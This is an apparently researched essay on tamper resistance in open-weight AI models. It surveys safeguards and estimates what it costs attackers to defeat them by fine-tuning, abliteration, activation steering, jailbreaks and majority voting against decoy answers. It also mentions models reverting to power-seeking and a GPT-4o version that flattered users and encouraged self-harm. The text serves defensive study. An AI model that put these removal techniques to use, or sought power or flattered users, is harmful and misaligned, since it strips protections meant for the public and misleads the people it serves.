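# Tamper resistance in open-weight AI models as a matter of attacker cost

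## Open-weight models, their safeguards and how they are altered

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Before release, developers usually train such models to decline dangerous requests, and some try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. These protections, which are trained into the parameters, are called safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds when someone with a copy of the model tries to defeat it.

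Closed models stay on the developer's servers, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Dangerous abilities that appear first in closed models therefore tend to reach open-weight ones fairly soon.

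### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and large models have hundreds of billions of weights. The weights encode what a model has learned and how it tends to behave, and anyone who has the file containing them and suitable hardware can run the model.

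Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment, made after a batch of text, is a training step. Researchers measure the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. By a common approximation, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small research models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which by this rule took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model.

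Most of a model's training happens in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns general knowledge from a very large and varied body of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, using the same kind of training step. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion tokens in the original training.

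Fine-tuning works the same way whoever uses it. A developer fine-tunes a raw model into a polite assistant, a hospital fine-tunes the assistant to draft medical notes, and an attacker fine-tunes it to answer requests it used to refuse. Much of the difficulty of tamper resistance comes from trying to block the attacker's fine-tuning while still allowing the hospital's.

### Why filters and monitors drop out

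A company that runs a closed model can add protections outside the weights. Separate programs screen what users ask and what the model answers, staff watch for patterns of abuse, and the company can close accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine decides which other programs run beside it, and the developer gets no record of the conversation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls outside filters valuable to publish with a model but trivial for its users to disable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) still recommends them because they prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misusers and give honest developers something to build on. Outside filters do not stop a deliberate attacker, so the only remaining protection against one is the safeguards in the weights.

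### Safeguards in the weights

Trained refusal is the most familiar safeguard. The developer fine-tunes the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or uses reinforcement learning to reward the answers that human raters prefer. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) write in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that these methods give substantial protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, but that a handful of fine-tuning steps can undo them. One explanation, from Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in an epigraph to *Deep Ignorance*, is that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over its existing abilities. A model that refuses to explain something therefore usually still has the knowledge to do so.

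Developers also train models not to pursue certain goals, such as gaining power or resisting correction, whatever their task. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* describes training on feedback from another AI model that follows a list of written principles, and reports that this effectively stopped models from expressing a desire for power or self-preservation. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, a long account of the values it intends for its models, similarly in training, but concedes that the models' behaviour might not always match it.

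A more theoretical literature deals with shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls for agents that, in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent a shutdown request. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) got agents to accept such requests by altering their training goal, whereas agents given standard training did not accept them. Those experiments used gridworlds, which are toy environments made of squares, so they provide little evidence about language models and none about an owner who wants to remove the limit. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is more relevant. It shaped language models' dispositions through the choice of pretraining text. These dispositions stayed roughly level through a further 728 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, but the experiment did not include deliberate attempts to break them.

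*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes unlearning as a method that could selectively erase high-risk knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while preserving its useful abilities. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger techniques, works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Training keeps these activations steady on harmless text. On harmful text, it pushes them in a direction unrelated to their original one, which makes the model's processing incoherent. However, Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning techniques have obscured hazardous knowledge without removing it.

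Another approach trains the model against simulated tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, run short fine-tuning attacks on it, measure how harmful the attacked versions have become, and adjust the original weights so that the same attacks would achieve less. They repeat this for hundreds of rounds. In simplified notation, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

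a · E[H(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

where H is low if the model is still of no use for the harmful purpose after an attack, E averages over a set of simulated attacks, R is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance between the two aims. The R term is essential, because overwriting the weights with random numbers would resist every attack and leave nothing worth releasing.

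The choice of H mattered a great deal. When the training tried to make the attacker's error large, the model learned to raise that error sharply for only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. A measure that rewarded uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions thwarted the simulated attack throughout. The finished method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in its developers' own tests, which used up to 26 different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR, and cite two later studies in which it performed poorly against fine-tuning attacks and left models less fluent and less capable.

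Data filtering is the earliest safeguard: it leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* first checks every document against a list of technical terms from weapons-related biology. More than 90 per cent of documents pass without further checks. A small classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, can then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than one per cent of the compute spent on training. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and resisted fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

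That is the best result of its kind so far, but it has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole domains of science and engineering but does not produce durable safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Filtering therefore cannot replace trained refusal, or probably limits on what a model will pursue, because neither is a body of knowledge that developers can leave out of the training data.

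### What tampering covers

Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal computation to defeat a safeguard. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, draw the line between tampering and attacks that work only through the model's input. A jailbreak leaves the model as it was, so it is not tampering, and it threatens closed models too. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the word a different sense, secret interference with a system while its developers are still building it.)

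Researchers have studied fine-tuning more than any other form of tampering. An attacker can also edit the weights without any training, for instance by deleting some of them or merging the model with another, or can leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations while the model runs. Altering activations appears to weaken trained limits on a model's goals as well as its refusals. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found that most of the models tested went back to seeking power in a majority of test scenarios after this kind of interference, although one held up well. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has yet studied the alternatives to fine-tuning adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. A developer would therefore want evidence of how a safeguard performs against these other attacks as well as against fine-tuning.

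An attack also has to leave the model useful. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of standard tests, counts a model as successfully tampered with if it complies with more unsafe requests while its general abilities largely survive. The suite also recognises accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for an innocent purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. The question of how expensive it should be to remove safeguards concerns malicious tampering, since cost does not deter accidents.

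### One move for the developer

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but copies remain on private machines and other sites. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Tampered copies cannot be recalled either, so once one person removes a safeguard, everybody who downloads the altered model can use it without that safeguard.

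A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and wants. In the one Tamirisa and colleagues use, the developer chooses a safeguard and releases the model, and then the attacker acts. The attacker has unrestricted access to the weights but limited compute. In game theory terms, the developer has to choose the safeguard that performs best against its worst-case attack, because the attacker sees the safeguard before choosing how to respond. *TamperBench* also assumes an attacker who can read every weight and internal state.

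The attacker has other advantages besides moving last. A failed attempt wastes only compute and effort, and it happens on a private machine where the developer cannot see it. The attacker can also wait and use a method published years after the release. When attacks broke early versions of TAR in the laboratory, Tamirisa and colleagues could change the method and test again, but a developer can no longer do that once the weights are released. Some developers delay releasing the weights. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and published the weights last, which gave it several chances to find faults while it could still act on them.

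Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that practical defences can at best make this "sufficiently onerous". Tse and colleagues describe a growing family of more ambitious techniques, meant to make removing safeguards take an effort closer to that of retraining the model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues had already excluded from consideration any attacker willing to use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards anyway. Both positions assume that a safeguard can be removed with enough resources, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether removal can be made difficult enough to matter. This leaves open whether it is worth making removal harder if a determined attacker can always succeed in the end.

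## The argument that safeguards can only be made costly to remove

Many researchers think the effort is worthwhile, because an attack can be possible and still cost more than most attackers are able to pay. Their argument runs like this:

1. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can read and change every parameter.
2. With enough data and training, the holder can restore any behaviour that a safeguard suppresses.
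3. So no safeguard in the weights comes with a guarantee.
4. Attackers have limited compute, data, skill, time and money.
5. So developers should make safeguards expensive to remove, ideally about as expensive as training an equally capable model from scratch.

Casper and colleagues, who used the phrase "sufficiently onerous", hold most of this view. The comparison with training from scratch comes from an earlier paper. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed models so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". It gave formulas for the attacker's extra data and compute, and tested the idea on a very small language model. Henderson and colleagues were concerned with leaks as well as open releases. Meta had restricted access to its Llama model but the weights leaked, so they expected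 the parameters of capable models to become generally available eventually, whatever the developers intended.

Removal cost is the least an attacker must spend to defeat a safeguard while keeping the model useful. Retraining cost is the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch without the safeguard.

### Strong and weak resistance

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) puts the difference between a guarantee and a cost into formulas. A defender releases a protected model M\*, and an attacker fine-tunes it on a harmful dataset D. After t training steps the attacker has M\*[t]. A function f scores how harmful that model is (it could be a program that rates toxic language), and φ is the highest score the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that

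f(M\*[t], D) ≤ φ for every t in T

where T covers all the step counts open to the attacker. Weak resistance allows the model to cross the threshold eventually. The paper writes it as

max_t f(M\*[t], D) ≤ φ

and explains that max_t here stands for a number of steps. The safeguard has to hold for at least that many, and the defender tries to make the number as large as possible. A safeguard that fails at step 501 is weakly resistant up to 500 steps, and one that never fails is strongly resistant.

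The meaning of strong resistance depends on T. The paper describes strong resistance as a defence against an unlimited number of steps, but it also uses T for the attacker's compute budget. If the budget is finite, strong resistance is only weak resistance that outlasts the attacker's budget. If it is infinite and the attacker may train in any way, no model can meet the definition, because the attacker can always start from random weights. The paper avoids this case by assuming that the attacker lacks the resources to train a model from scratch.

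Besides resistance, *Immunization* requires a good defence to leave the model about as capable as before and to work against harmful data the defender has never seen. The paper adds an optional condition that harmless fine-tuning should still work. If it didn't, people with innocent projects would also have a reason to break the safeguard, and attackers could then use what those people published.

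### What the premises support

The holder of an open-weight model by definition controls every parameter, so developers cannot protect a safeguard by hiding how it works. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) applies Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a defence must hold even when the attacker knows exactly how the defender built it. Some simple defences do not meet this standard. For example, a developer can scale one layer of weights up and a neighbouring layer down, so that the model gives the same answers but takes longer to fine-tune. An attacker who inspects the weights will see the imbalance and can correct it with almost no effort.

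The premise that enough data and training can restore any behaviour is also true, but trivially so, because an attacker can discard the released weights and train a new model, which nothing in those weights can prevent. An attacker can also use distillation, training a new model to imitate the released one's outputs and then fine-tuning the copy. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which deals with open-weight image generators, excludes training a replacement on the model's outputs because no defence in the weights can withstand it in principle. Sakamoto and colleagues put the cost of distillation at the same order of magnitude as that of pretraining.

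The premise that any safeguard can be removed holds because an attacker can retrain the model, but it doesn't establish how much effort the best attack takes. It would be equally true if the quickest way to remove a safeguard took a year on a supercomputer or ten minutes on a laptop. Only experiments can measure that effort, and so far their results have mostly favoured the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second key update, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. This finding applies to particular techniques, and a better one could make safeguards harder to remove even though the premise would still be true.

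What counts as "enough data" also depends on the safeguard. Anyone can write examples of a model agreeing to requests it used to refuse, so data is hardly an obstacle to removing trained refusal. Teaching a model a dangerous subject that its developer filtered out requires accurate material, and perhaps someone who can tell whether it is accurate. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much this requirement hinders attackers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a model that lacks knowledge will not necessarily be slow to learn it.

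Together, these premises rule out a safeguard that holds against every possible attacker, but they allow weak resistance, meaning a safeguard that holds against a named kind of attack up to a stated expense. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, write that there is currently no known method to definitively prevent people from training open weights. Their claim concerns existing methods and leaves room for methods that make such training expensive.

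The argument for making safeguards costly to remove, given that none can be guaranteed to hold, also assumes that attackers have limited budgets. Without that assumption, the claim that every safeguard can fail could equally support giving up on safeguards or keeping dangerous models closed. Raising the cost is useful only if some of the people who would do harm cannot afford it or would not bother.

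Researchers usually assume this. Sakamoto and colleagues consider only attackers whose budgets are far below the cost of pretraining or distillation. *Immunization* predicts that training from scratch will remain too expensive for most attackers, and leaves the exceptions to compute governance (controls on access to large amounts of computing power). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports the assumption, noting that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern.

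However, an attacker who cannot afford to retrain a model may still be able to afford to fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A budget limit of millions of dollars would not prevent it. And since everyone can use a single unlocked copy once they download it, the largest budget among the attackers matters more than the typical one.

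The last part of the conclusion, that removing a safeguard should ideally cost about as much as retraining, has a separate justification. An attacker who must spend as much on tampering as on training a new model gains nothing from downloading the weights, at least for the harmful purpose. Retraining cost is therefore a sensible ideal for judging how much a release adds to the danger. Meeting it would not make the harm impossible, since a government that can pay for a training run can also pay to remove the safeguard.

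### How encryption differs

Enough computing power would also break nearly all encryption, so a defence is not weak merely because enough resources would defeat it. An encrypted message is unreadable without a key, which is a string of binary digits. An attacker can try every possible key, and the message is safe only because this takes too long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a home computer in 2004 could test them all in a little under two weeks. In 1998 a group of enthusiasts built a machine for $250,000 that could break a 56-bit key. A machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

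The defender has a great advantage here. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search and costs the user almost nothing. By lengthening the key, the defender can put that search beyond any budget. A developer who releases weights has no equivalent, because removal cost is a minimum over all the attacks that work:

removal cost = min(cost of attack 1, cost of attack 2, …, retraining cost)

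Retraining is always on the list, so removal cost can never exceed it, however good the safeguard.

This ceiling is low by the standards of cryptography. Training each of O'Brien and colleagues' research models took 2.3 × 10²² operations, or roughly 2⁷⁴. That would be enough to try every 74-bit key if testing a key took one operation, but it takes many, so the equivalent key is shorter. By 2012, experts were already advising keys of at least 84 bits to protect against a large intelligence agency. Bigger models have higher ceilings, but a thousand times more training compute adds only about ten bits.

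Encryption also depends on a secret key that the sender and the intended reader share and the eavesdropper lacks. In an open release, the hospital and the attacker download the same file, which must contain everything needed to run the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found a way to slow fine-tuning by an adjustable amount, which seems somewhat like lengthening a key, but they also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can restore the original speed with only a linear increase in the model's size.

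Ciphers do weaken with time. Designers gave the cipher Triple DES a 168-bit key, and a later attack cut its effective strength to 112 bits. Organisations deal with this by replacing what they use, and NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, guidance from the US standards institute, covers the move to stronger keys and more robust algorithms. Developers cannot do the same for weights they have already released. (Encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded have the same problem.)

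### Hardware locks and encrypted weights

Some proposals try to avoid the argument by limiting what a model's holder can do with it. *Immunization* suggests that cryptographic methods could provide strong resistance if nobody could modify the weights without authorisation.

One approach ties a model to particular hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and Saravanan, 2024) presents two ways to do this. The first makes the model incompatible with quantization, a common form of compression that stores weights with less precision. The second links the model's operation to hardware traits, such as the number of clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. The locks added negligible overhead for authorised users. Anyone else would need specialised hardware or major adjustments to the model, which the paper describes as making unauthorised use "inconvenient". The locks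 therefore raise the cost of unauthorised use, which is consistent with the argument that safeguards can only be made costly to remove.

Hardware enclaves are a more demanding form of protection. They are isolated areas of a processor, with keys fused into the chip, that encrypt any data leaving them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends them for keeping weights encrypted even from attackers who have broken into the developer's servers. After a public release, the attacker would own the machine and have as much time with it as they liked, which is harder to defend against than a break-in.

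Developers can also encrypt the weight file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format that makes a copied file useless to anyone without permission to decrypt it. Its stated purpose is to protect closed-weight models. Authorised users still decrypt the weights to run them, so the format is better at stopping outsiders from using a model than at stopping customers from tampering with it.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. In the version that Casper and colleagues consider, the developer releases an encrypted model, and only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. They report that existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. According to *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), such cryptographic methods involve orders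 of magnitude more delay and computation than normal use.

Yang and colleagues also examined TaylorMLP, a scheme that needs less computation and publishes a transformed version of the weights. Users can run the model from this version, up to eight times more slowly than usual, but are not supposed to be able to recover the original weights, which Yang and colleagues managed to do. They add that keeping the exact weights secret would be weak security even if it succeeded, because some practical attacks do not need them.

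*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) comes closest to the ideal. In its design, many participants train and run a model together, and none of them ever holds a usable full set of weights. Mathematical transformations make pieces from different versions incompatible. When the researchers joined mismatched pieces of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined model predicted text about as badly as an untrained network. Repairing it by fine-tuning took roughly 60 per cent of the compute needed to reach the same quality from scratch.

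Casper and colleagues reply that deployments using hardware locks or homomorphic encryption are not open-weight releases in the traditional sense, since users cannot run the full model independently. They treat such deployments as possible stages on the way to a full release. The same reply applies to a model that exists only in pieces across a network. These schemes avoid the argument because the holder does not control every parameter, but that restriction also removes some of the independence that makes people want open weights. A developer might well accept that trade for a dangerous model, but the result would not be an open release.

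### Whether the standard is too lenient or too strict

One worry is that this argument gives developers an excuse. A company could release a model whose safeguards can be removed in minutes and say that nobody could have done better, because every safeguard can fail. *Immunization*, by contrast, holds that a model is fundamentally unsafe if its safeguards are easy to remove, however well it behaves before anyone tampers with it. Henderson and colleagues warned against over-confidence in their own method.

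Inconsistent testing and sparse reporting make the excuse easier to use. According to *TamperBench*, studies use different attacks, threat models and measures, so their claims of resistance are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues fear that the lack of common tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

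A developer who has to state what it costs to remove a safeguard, and with which attacks, cannot use this argument to pass off a $40 barrier as the best anyone could do. The cost also has to be given in dollars, not just as a multiple. Sakamoto and colleagues rebuilt parts of a small language model so that it runs almost as well as before but is harder to train further. In their main fine-tuning test, the modified model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation as the original to reach the same quality. That is a real slowdown, but it would raise the cost of a $40 attack to only about $256.

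A small barrier can still be useful. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime", where motivated attackers vary in skill and budget. Making fine-tuning somewhat slower may help prevent accidental misuse, but a developer who offers it as evidence of protection against attackers is claiming too much.

The opposite complaint is that the standard is unattainable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the problem with an older machine-learning problem, stopping small changes to an image from fooling a program that classifies it. That problem remains largely unsolved after more than a decade of research, even though the attacker can change only the input. An attacker with open weights can also change the model. Evaluators must then search a much larger space of possible attacks, often with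 a thousand times as many dimensions. Sakamoto and colleagues add a difficulty of principle for defences built through training. The developer uses optimisation to find weights that resist optimisation, and the attacker has the same information about which way to adjust them.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon bring removal cost close to retraining cost for a model that people can freely run and modify. A regulation requiring this before release would, on present evidence, amount to a ban on open weights for any model it covered. In the argument, however, retraining cost is an ideal rather than a minimum. A safeguard that costs far less to remove is still worth having if some would-be attackers can't afford to remove it, though a barrier of tens of dollars probably doesn't meet even that standard.

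## Removal cost and how it compares with retraining

A price in tens of dollars covers only computing time. An attacker may also need harmful training material, the skill to use it, money for attempts that fail, and some way of checking that the altered model's answers are correct. Each attack's total therefore has five parts, and removal cost is the smallest such total:

removal cost = min over successful attacks of (compute + data + skill + failed attempts + checking)

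The removal cost depends partly on how harmful and how useful the altered model must be for an evaluator to count the attack as successful. If a model has recovered half of its knowledge of a dangerous subject, evaluators using different thresholds can disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

The removal cost is the lowest total cost of any single attack. Adding the lowest compute requirement from one attack to the lowest data requirement from another would be a mistake, because there may be no single attack that achieves both. For example, editing out refusals takes very little compute and no dangerous material, but it cannot restore knowledge that the developer filtered out. Restoring that knowledge takes fine-tuning, which needs both compute and dangerous material.

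Studies rarely report all five parts, and they measure effort in different units. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort among the competing measures. Steps are especially hard to compare because one step can process any amount of text. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 steps but processed only about as much text as 70 steps of their pretraining.

### The price of one attack

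That attack makes a good worked example, because the same paper gives the cost of pretraining. Pretraining on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. For the attack's 300 million tokens, the same rule gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The attack therefore takes about 0.05 per cent of the pretraining compute, or one part in 1,800. The six and the parameter count cancel out, so this ratio is the number of tokens used in the attack divided by the number used in pretraining.

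Converting compute to dollars requires knowing how fast the chips run in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that their pretraining used about 8.3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. One pretraining run used 128 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips for about five days, or 15,632 chip-hours. One part in 1,800 of that is 8.5 chip-hours.

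EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, the attack costs about $25 and the pretraining run about $46,000. An index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at $2.82, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October. Across this range of rents, the attack costs between $23 and $30.

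The number of hours is less certain than the price. Fine-tuning on a couple of chips is often less efficient than pretraining on a well-tuned cluster. O'Brien and colleagues made four runs and report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. If each run took 17 hours, one attack used 34 chip-hours. That would cost $100 at the H100 price, or $234 at the $6.88 an hour that EconoTimes gives for the H200, whose price had risen by almost 15 per cent in a week. If the 17 hours covered all four runs, each run took 8.5 chip-hours, exactly the estimate from the pretraining figures.

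Published estimates for attacks like this one fall within the same range. Casper and colleagues put the cost at "tens of dollars", at the low end, and another estimate, of about $200, is near the top. Casper and colleagues also suggest that such an attack may take only minutes, which is harder to match. An attack that uses eight and a half chip-hours would finish in four minutes only if the attacker rented about as many chips as the original developers used, though a 1,000-step attack on eight chips would also finish within minutes.

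These figures give the cost of the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. Their filtered models largely withstood it, so the figures are not removal costs. More fine-tuning of the same kind would cost more, though a cleverer attack might cost less.

### Attempts that fail

Fine-tuning has many settings, and an attacker rarely finds good ones on the first try. Henderson and colleagues allowed their simulated attacker 50 trial runs. Making 50 full-length runs on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would raise the attacker's cost from $25 to about $1,250, or from $234 to $11,700. Even the lower total corresponds to 2.7 per cent of the pretraining compute, compared with 0.05 per cent for a single run.

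Fifty times the price of one run probably overestimates the attacker's cost, since a sensible attacker would test settings on small samples first and stop hopeless runs early. The search also ends once one set of settings works. Anyone who learns those settings can skip the search, and anyone who downloads the finished model can skip the fine-tuning as well. An accurate estimate therefore includes the cost of the search for the first attacker but not for those who reuse the result.

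### Data and skill

The $25 also leaves out the cost of the training material. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with text from 24,453 scientific papers that other researchers had already gathered and sorted. An attacker without such a collection would have to assemble one.

Removing refusals takes much less effort. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes abliteration, an edit that finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. It needs no further training or carefully chosen data and takes minutes on consumer hardware. Russinovich also cites a reinforcement-learning attack that starts from a single unlabelled prompt.

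Skill is the hardest component to estimate. Textbook abliteration can fail on newer models, removing the refusals without exposing the knowledge behind them, whereas recipes developed by hobbyists succeed on the same models. This suggests that expertise still matters for the first attacker. It matters much less for everyone else because, according to Russinovich, abliterated versions of essentially every popular model appear online within days of the model's release. Anyone who wants one only needs to know how to download it. AI agents that can write and debug training code probably reduce the skill required further, even for the first attacker.

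One person can supply the compute, data and skill needed to alter a model, and work through the failed attempts, on behalf of everyone who later uses it. But anyone who means to act on the altered model's instructions still has to find out whether those particular instructions are right, and can reuse somebody else's check only if that person asked the same question.

### False answers and the cost of checking

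*Fool's Gold* tries to increase the work of checking a model's answers. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that attackers will remove the model's refusals, so the defense changes the answers they get afterward. The defended model refuses dangerous requests as usual. After an attack, it often answers fluently and confidently but gets at least one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps. Nothing marks the wrong answers, so the attacker has to check them all.

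The training simulates abliteration. When the simulated attack is on, the model learns to give false answers, or decoys. When it is off, the model learns to keep refusing dangerous requests and to answer harmless ones as before. In a second stage, the researcher samples 16 answers from the attacked model for each training request, has another AI model judge them, and trains the defended model to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones.

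A side experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that training can make a model show a behaviour mainly after it has been attacked. A model that learned the phrase under simulated attack used it in 0.55 per cent of answers before a real attack and 99.98 per cent afterwards. With ordinary training, the rate fell from 78 per cent before the attack to 0.14 per cent afterwards.

Russinovich defended eight models from five families, then ran a fresh attack on each. Seven met the study's targets. Depending on the model, 51 to 90 per cent of their answers to unfamiliar dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20 per cent. After an attack, undefended models also produce fatal flaws in 2 to 45 per cent of answers, so only the extra checking caused by the defence can be attributed to it.

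An attacker can respond by asking the same question many times. If the correct value for each detail recurs while the false ones vary, a majority vote will find it. Russinovich tested this with 64 answers to each of 24 requests per model, and it worked far better on some models than on others.

| Model | Fatally flawed answers, undefended | Fatally flawed answers, defended | Procedures the vote rebuilt correctly, defended |
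| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

On Qwen3-14B, the vote rebuilt two of 24 procedures, compared with 18 for the undefended model. In a larger test of 74 requests on the same model, the vote gave a clear result 15 times, and ten of those results contained a false critical detail. On Qwen3.5-27B it gave 13 clear results, all correct, so for that model the defence adds little more than the work of generating 64 answers.

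The study then measures how much checking helps by giving the attacker of Qwen3-14B a perfect checker, which can confirm or reject a proposed value but cannot supply a new one. An attacker who checked nothing and acted only on clear votes got a fully correct procedure for 4 per cent of requests. Checking half the details raised this to 16 per cent, and checking all of them raised it to 42 per cent. Further checking would not have helped much, because one detail in five was not correct in any of the 64 answers.

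The usual signs that an attack has worked are also unreliable. In most comparisons, a standard automated grader of harmful answers gave the defended models nearly the same marks as the undefended ones, although the defended models got far more answers wrong. When Russinovich used reinforcement learning to make the defended Qwen3-14B more compliant, it stopped refusing. More than half of its answers still had fatal flaws, so an attacker who checked only for compliance would wrongly conclude that the attack had worked.

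Outside information weakens the defence considerably. In one test, Russinovich collected answers to 100 dangerous requests from an unrelated open model that does not refuse them, then fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on the answers without checking any. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83 to 30 per cent. The share of critical details the model got right rose from 16 to 38 per cent, still short of the 53 per cent an undefended model reached after an attack. Fine-tuning on deliberately falsified versions of the answers did not repair the defended model, and it cut the undefended model's share from 53 to 16 per cent. This attack therefore depends mainly on whether the harmful training data is true, and an attacker who cannot judge that may make the model worse.

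An attacker can get around the defence much more cheaply with a jailbreak, because the decoys appear only after an attack on the weights and a jailbreak leaves the weights alone. Jailbreak prompts got past the defended Qwen3-14B's refusals more than 98 per cent of the time, and the answers were about as accurate as the original model's. *Fool's Gold* adds to an attacker's costs only if the released model also resists jailbreaks, which this one did not. It also depends on nobody having an undefended copy of the same model, so it suits first releases but cannot protect models that are already public.

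The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main judge was GPT-4.1. A human expert confirmed 86 per cent of the fatal flaws it found, but also found many in answers it had passed. Adjusting for the expert's verdicts roughly halved the estimated improvement from the defence. A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9 per cent of the defended models' outputs might make the procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3 per cent of outputs that undefended models got wrong by accident. Innocent people who download an altered copy could also receive false answers. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

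Even so, the study shows that a safeguard can become harder to defeat without requiring more compute. An evaluator who counts only FLOP or training steps would conclude that *Fool's Gold* provides no defence.

### Data saved and compute saved

Whether a removal cost is high or low depends on what the attacker would otherwise have to do. Henderson and colleagues compared the released model with a randomly initialised one, an untrained network of the same design whose weights are random numbers. Using the released model may save an attacker data, compute or both, and they gave a formula for each.

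The first formula fixes the amount of data and compares results:

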